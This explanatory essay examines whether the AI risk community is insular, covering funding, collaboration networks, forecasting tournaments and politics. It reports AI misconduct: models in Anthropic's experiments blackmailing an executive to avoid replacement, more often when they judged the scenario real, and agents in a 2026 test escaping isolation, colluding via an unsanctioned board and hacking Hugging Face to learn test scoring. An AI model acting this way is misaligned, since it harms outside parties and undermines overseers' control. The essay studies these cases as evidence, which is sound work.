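Researchers can also be insular in their methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers who work on AI safety or ethics. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the disciplines together, so they probably missed the most isolated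 researchers.

### A map of who writes with whom

The largest attempt to measure the field's insularity covers far more people than the AI risk community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms associated with AI safety and 102 associated with AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. A language model then discarded irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by its share of safety terms and each author by their papers, then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

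They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent, so ethics was nearly as closed. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the percentage for each field. For every 100 collaborations within safety, the percentages imply about 77 within ethics and 36 between the fields, so 177 of the 213 stay within one field.

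Part of this result comes from the method, because two people who write a paper together share its score, which pushes them towards the same label. Quiggin found a cruder version of this problem in Wegman's map of climate scientists. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the connections. But either change also breaks the link between a paper's score and its authors' labels, so the comparison can't correct for the problem. They also didn't map another pair of neighbouring fields for comparison, which might look just as divided.

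Their data on indirect links suggest a less dramatic divide. They counted how often a chain of at most five collaborations connected two researchers.

| Pair of researchers | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |
| One in each | 16.9% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that 16.9 per cent is below the 21.5 per cent they would expect if the labels were random. But two ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The researchers therefore look more like a fairly dense safety group and a looser ethics group than like two closed groups.

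Whom the study counted matters more to someone judging a warning of catastrophe. Its safety terms include "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "AI robustness", so a researcher who tries to stop a chatbot from writing insults could count as a safety researcher without having considered extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes machines that resist correction.

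Both studies also left out forum posts, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints (papers posted online before review). Much of the AI risk community's work appears in these two forms, so the 73.5 per cent figure does not measure how closed that community is. The true figure could well be higher, because the community's most isolated members never publish at conferences.

### Where the money comes from

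Government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most nonprofits in the field turn to donors who already worry about advanced AI. Many of these donors have strong ties to effective altruism. Ford writes that the movement plays a small part in global health and animal welfare but dominates the funding and organisation of AI safety, partly because it took up the subject early.

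The most prominent grant-maker is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in late 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between January 2024 and late 2025, it gave more than $205 million to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI. It is a major funder of independent nonprofits. Its share of the whole field's funding is smaller if one includes the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves, but the companies rarely disclose how much they spend on them.

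Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Ford's criticisms of the field. This is modest evidence that the funder tolerates criticism. But outsiders should notice how often researchers, the people who train them and the people who report on them all apply to the same funder.

The field briefly had a second very large donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began financing it through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved that November as his exchange went bankrupt, which probably left the community more dependent on its remaining donors.

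A dominant funder can steer research without telling anyone what to find. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave funding as one reason the field appeals to academics: "Funders need grant recipients."

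The donors' interests don't all favour alarm. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. People with a stake in an AI company gain if the public thinks its products are powerful, but would lose a great deal if a government halted development.

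### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on how sponsors affect research comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

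The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual measures of quality. Even with well-run trials, a company can get the answer it wants by testing its drug against a weak competitor or by not publishing disappointing results. A reader who checks each study for mistakes may therefore find none and still get a biased view of the evidence.

A foundation has less to gain from a particular answer than a drug company does, because its donors could spend their money on another cause, such as malaria, if they learned that AI was safe. Its staff and grantees have more at stake. Many of the staff chose their careers on the assumption that the danger was real, and a grantee who concludes that it isn't weakens their own case for another grant.

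The Cochrane comparison would be hard to repeat for AI risk. Lundh and colleagues could compare industry-funded trials with trials of similar treatments that had other funding. Few funders without a prior view of AI risk have paid for research on it, so there is hardly any such research to use as a comparison.

### The money behind reassurance

The people who play down the danger often have richer sponsors. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Ford as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble getting clearance avoided some projects. A former OpenAI researcher said the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous, but they describe a filter like the one Nuño noticed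 in the AI risk literature, working in the opposite direction.

Companies and investors also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation and started with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

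The initial commitments to Leading the Future equaled about half the total Coefficient Giving gave to work on advanced AI in almost two years. The comparison is rough because the first sum pays mostly for campaigning and the second mostly for research and training. Campaign donations show what donors want from lawmakers but are little evidence of whether the donors are right.

Other people who offer reassurance about AI also have large commercial interests. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have been trying to spread a more positive message about AI. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI models, and Microsoft sells AI services.

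AI companies' incentives are more complicated than those of the tobacco industry, which denied that its product was dangerous. Ford describes a practice called safety-washing, in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, present themselves as the responsible developers and conclude that they must build it before someone worse does. Such a warning also advertises the product's power. An outsider should give more weight to statements that would hurt the company, such as an admission that its safety methods don't work.

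### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many people thought she had invented a compound word, though she may have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, whose team taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, at first believed Nim was forming sentences. After studying videotapes of the sessions, Terrace and colleagues concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been imitating signs his teachers had just made.

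Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared this episode with research on AI scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). An AI schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Summerfield's group saw the same faults in both fields: researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

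They also blamed insularity. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they observed that the papers came mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Such people may be prone to interpret ambiguous behaviour as rebellion. Many of the critics work for a government institute that studies dangers from AI, which makes their criticism more credible. They wanted better experiments because they took the danger seriously.

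Some of the research answers part of the criticism. Researchers can run a language model thousands of times and change a single detail each time, which nobody could do with the chimpanzee Nim. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models working for a fictional company had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. The blackmail largely disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the models' assigned goals, so it was a response to something in the situation rather than a random output picked out as an anecdote.

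The same experiments also show how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested. The difference suggests that artificial tests may understate the problem, but it could also mean that the model was following the conventions of a thriller whenever the story was convincing enough.

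By September 2026 there was also evidence that models do harm outside invented scenarios. Curi and Caputo mention a series of episodes in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked outside companies. An agent that breaks into a company to complete its assigned task is reckless, but it is not necessarily hiding a goal of its own. To show that an agent is scheming, researchers still need the careful comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

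### Concern outside the circle

Some of the best-known people who warn about AI built their careers outside the AI risk community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio had thought these dangers remote, but began warning about them the same year. Neither needed the community for money or standing, so their agreement carries the extra weight that Bennington gives to converts.

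Open Philanthropy, one of the field's usual donors, later helped fund LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025, but that grant came two years after he changed his mind and can't explain why he did. Still, his change of mind and Hinton's shouldn't be treated as fully independent, since the two have influenced each other's work for decades. LeCun, who knows the technology equally well, has consistently dismissed the fear of extinction.

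Surveys reach many more people who have no connection with the community. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

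| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so respondents should have given a lower probability for the second question than for the first, but the median was twice as high. Mentioning a specific mechanism evidently made the outcome seem more likely, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance.

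The low response rate could have biased the results, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future. If nobody who ignored the email would have given an estimate of 10 per cent or more, only 6 to 8 per cent of those contacted would hold that view, though the true share is almost certainly higher. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the bias by revealing little about the subject in the invitation. But AI Impacts is part of the AI risk community and has received money from Open Philanthropy, so the same result from an unconnected group would be more convincing.

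Publishing on machine learning also doesn't make someone a good forecaster, which is one reason other researchers have held forecasting tournaments on AI risk. In the 2022 version of the survey, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and a shift that large suggests the researchers surveyed had little to go on. The survey is also three years old now, and the field has changed enormously since.

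The surveys are relevant to the charge of insularity mainly because their respondents were chosen for their publications, not their beliefs. The results make it hard to argue that only a small clique takes the danger seriously. They offer less support for the very high estimates that some members of the community give.

### The charge becomes political

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He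 estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

People immediately began to argue about Coxon's motives. He told Axios that he had left two months before his stock options vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026). In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt, but alleged that he had held it long before he joined the industry and had timed his exit with the help of an organised network. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* on the conservative site RedState, alleged that a public relations firm had been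 involved, which Coxon had denied.

If Goertzel is right about Coxon's history, the resignation is weaker evidence of danger, because someone who feared AI before joining a company would be more likely to leave in alarm whatever he saw there. A publicist's help would matter less, because it could explain why so many people read the warning but not why Coxon believed it. Hubinger's reply deserves more attention than either accusation. His 10 per cent is a personal guess, but he was in a good position to know whether Anthropic had a plan, and his answer embarrassed his employer.

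Within a week the Trump administration was using the community's insularity to argue against its warnings. Several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, and Trump told Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Department of War (the Pentagon) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", his term for organisations linked to effective altruism that want tougher regulation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

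Later that month a memo circulated in the White House in which one of Trump's political advisers claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the network's builders. Some of the ties in the memo are real, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, and Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and concern for shrimp, which have no bearing on what AI systems can do.

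The effective altruism movement is rather uniform. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70 per cent leaned left, about 69 per cent were male and 75 per cent were white, with an average age of 32. Similar backgrounds were among the best predictors of groupthink in McCauley's study of government decisions. But many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare, and many people who fear AI have never belonged to the movement, so the survey does not describe the AI risk community itself.

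Critics on the left attacked effective altruism for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic in October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. On this view effective altruists were useful to the AI industry's owners, whereas Trump's officials treated them as a threat to the industry. Those officials belonged to a well-connected circle of their own. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes a durable "marriage of convenience" between Trump's political movement and Silicon Valley.

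Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were using the attack on effective altruism to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI. If so, it had not worked by late September, when 63 per cent of Americans in a Politico poll thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The fear is no longer confined to a small movement, but it is not much evidence that the danger is real, since most people have heard about it from the same few experts and companies.

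The attacks could make the community more closed, as hostility seems to have done to the climate scientists at East Anglia. Ford's article and McLean's interviews contain frank criticism from insiders, who spoke before the White House took an interest in the field. A researcher who now admits that a popular argument for AI risk is weak has to expect the next memo to quote the admission.

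## Do outsiders who study the AI arguments come to share them?

The machine-learning researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey did not have to study the case for catastrophe first. If that case is strong, capable people with no ties to the AI risk community should find it more convincing after reading it and arguing with its defenders. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested this twice. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, who led the most rigorous historical test of groupthink and later studied superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

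### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate these dangers seldom state the probability they start from. FRI wanted both groups to record theirs.

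Hadshar, who wrote about the results with FRI, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what another team had concluded. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They also rewarded persuasive explanations, which gave everyone a reason to share their best arguments.

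FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results in 2023. In these results, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the AI figures come from the AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
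| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were more pessimistic about every danger, but the groups differed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but they suspect that people looked for confirmation of their existing beliefs because a forecast about 2100 could not be proved wrong soon enough to embarrass them.

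As evidence, they point out that participants who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else would be, as one would expect of people who mostly talk to those who agree with them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, later wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

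Other readers blamed the tournament, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several of them. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. McCluskey had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers. Another participant complained that team discussions had dwindled. FRI designed its second study partly to address these objections.

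### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The second study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out what would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 and appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. FRI recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. It also recruited eleven concerned experts whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. These were a mixture of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

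Open Philanthropy, the community's main funder, paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts. The case for danger therefore probably had capable advocates. Open Philanthropy also had little to gain from a finding that these experts persuaded almost nobody, so its involvement doesn't make that finding less credible.

The way the study recruited sceptics is a bigger limitation. Anyone the tournament had already persuaded no longer put the risk below 1 per cent and could not join as a sceptic, so the study tested the arguments on people who had already resisted them. It is better suited to finding out why such people disagree than to estimating how many outsiders the arguments would convince.

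The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned experts had no equivalent reading list. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for evidence that might change their minds. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned expert for 31.

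| Estimated chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Median concerned expert | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the concerned experts | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not move in a clear direction. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one mentioned learning something about the base rate at which other species had died out after humans arrived.

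Part of the gap could have come from the definition of an existential catastrophe. It covered human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1 per cent, but the concerned experts' rose to 32 per cent.

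### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer term, or that their worldviews differed in ways that went beyond AI.

They found moderate evidence that the two groups had engaged with each other's arguments. At the end of the project, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Each group could explain, for example, that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and that the concerned experts considered alignment an unsolved technical problem.

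A reader of FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed an important omission in the sceptics' account of the concerned experts' arguments. It left out the first argument on the concerned experts' own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics usually reasoned instead from the many things that would have to go wrong.

Most of the disagreement can come from whether people start with the steps needed for extinction or the steps needed for survival. Suppose extinction requires five events, each with a 25 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have. Its probability is then 0.25^5, or about 0.1 per cent. If survival instead requires three successes, each with a 90 per cent chance, its probability is 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe. The inputs are invented, and none looks extreme, but the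 results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Someone could recite every argument on the other side without ever trying the calculation from the other side's starting point.

### What would change their minds

In the study, a crux was a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the danger. FRI wanted cruxes that people could settle by 2030. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four longer questions. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". A good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect on the estimate. The sceptics would have raised their estimate to 1.3 per cent if AI had caused two disasters of increasing size, but they thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn little from the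 question.

The question with the most potential to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned expert gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent.

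Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair of participants, called Blake and Yael, whose estimates began 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer were yes, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it were no, Yael would become less worried and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The groups would therefore move closer mainly if nothing alarming happened. On balance, the gap should shrink by about 1.2 points, or 5 per cent.

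For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The table shows how much the median participant expected to learn from these questions, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe was coming.

| Question about 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
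| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers have halved their estimates? | 0% | 2.43% |

The median concerned expert's estimate would drop to 6 per cent if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, and would rise to about 32 per cent if they did not. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. One of them explained that the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

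Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is just conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. This is sensible reasoning, and Bennington's case for taking converts seriously rests on a similar idea. But each group put much more weight on conversions among its own members, and the sceptics put none on conversions among alignment researchers. A surprising result might therefore have to persuade someone inside a group before the rest took much notice.

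This partly resembles Nguyen's echo chamber, in which members trust insiders and discount everyone else. But seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned experts said they were satisfied with the other group, so they had not dismissed each other as dishonest. The effects were also small. Peers ranked first among cruxes that were all weak, and even 2.43 per cent is far from enough to settle the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues looked instead at each participant's personal best question, the median was 9.5 per cent for the sceptics and 5.3 per cent for the concerned experts.

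### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned expert gave 88 per cent. At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

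| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is the median of separate answers, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100 per cent. The last row implies a 30 per cent chance of disaster for the sceptics and a 40 per cent chance for the concerned experts. The concerned experts expected the danger within decades, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

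This agreement has limited significance, because the questions covered outcomes much milder than extinction and people have no record of forecasting anything a thousand years ahead. Two groups can also give similar answers because neither has any idea. Still, the agreement suggests that the sceptics did not consider the danger absurd. Several thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. For a minister deciding whether to act, the disagreement is therefore smaller than the gap between 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent suggests.

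Many of the remaining differences had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future seldom prove right. The concerned experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would destroy humanity, while the concerned experts thought it was that humanity would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than itself.

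### Whose forecasts came true?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be scored. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Here are the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of that progress.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
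|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

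On each of the four measures, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results are closely related, because language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, and the odds would be about 65 to 1.

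Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

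FRI also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. A government therefore can't settle the dispute by adopting the best forecasters' view, because the best forecasters were spread across the range of opinion.

The scores are more useful for judging particular arguments. Some sceptics had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone, and faster progress weakens that argument. It has much less bearing on whether an advanced system would want to harm people or whether humans could stop it.

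Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later examined 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism. He also scored his own predictions and concluded that he had underestimated progress too.

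### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration often said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would impress them more than theory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

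This is evidence for some of what the concerned experts predicted. The agents got around restrictions, worked together without permission and harmed an outside company in pursuit of an ordinary goal. But it does not meet METR's crux from 2023, which required models to be able to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Breaking into a company for information about a test shows at most part of this ability.

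Another of the 2023 questions comes closer. It was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it had sought power, and autonomous hacking was one of the behaviours that would count. The hacking has now happened, but a "yes" also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system because of it. The median sceptic expected a "yes" to raise their estimate only from 0.12 to 0.20 per cent, while the median concerned expert expected it to raise theirs to 30 per cent.

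Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to one of several famous problems in mathematics, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics put it at 20 per cent and the concerned experts at 10. The answer already seems to be yes, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, was produced with AI and appeared in November 2026. The question was a poor crux, however, and the median sceptic expected to learn nothing about the danger from the answer.

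It is hard to know whether the break-in has changed anyone's estimate. FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and could find out by asking them the same questions again. FRI first repeated an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, in the panel's eighth round, which its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, which included a question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. FRI had put that round online by early July, so the panel very probably answered before the break-in.

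The panel's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). FRI was still citing these figures on 11 September, two months after the break-in, so they can't show how the incident affected opinion. They also look low beside the 12 per cent the tournament's AI experts gave for 2100. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, about 4 per cent would fall before 2050, and many people who fear AI expect the danger to come early. The two samples contain different experts, so the lower figure doesn't prove that anyone became less worried. The difference may be due to who was counted as an expert.

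Such figures also depend on careful wording. A commenter on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* objected that its report presented some answers as probabilities when FRI hadn't asked the panel for them, and FRI changed the wording.

Even the sceptics' promise to respond to demonstrations may be unreliable, because people are poor at predicting what will change their minds. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned expert expected to raise their estimate to 37 per cent if AI caused two escalating disasters. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median answer was 17 per cent, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned experts also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because of policy. A sceptic could likewise dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a case of agents built for a hacking test attacking the wrong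 target.

### Why the gap stayed open

Conversions are uncommon even when scholars collaborate with their opponents on less frightening subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The lack of conversions over AI is therefore fairly ordinary, though the gap that remained was unusually large.

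Selection into the community explains some of the gap between experts and outsiders, and FRI added to that selection by choosing the concerned experts partly for their concern. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were a fairer sample of outsiders, because they had qualified by forecasting other subjects accurately. They spent months considering the arguments, but their estimates of the risk stayed far below the experts'. If the case for a high risk convinced most able people who examined it, more of them should have raised their estimates. Their continued disagreement makes agreement inside the community weaker evidence that the arguments are compelling.

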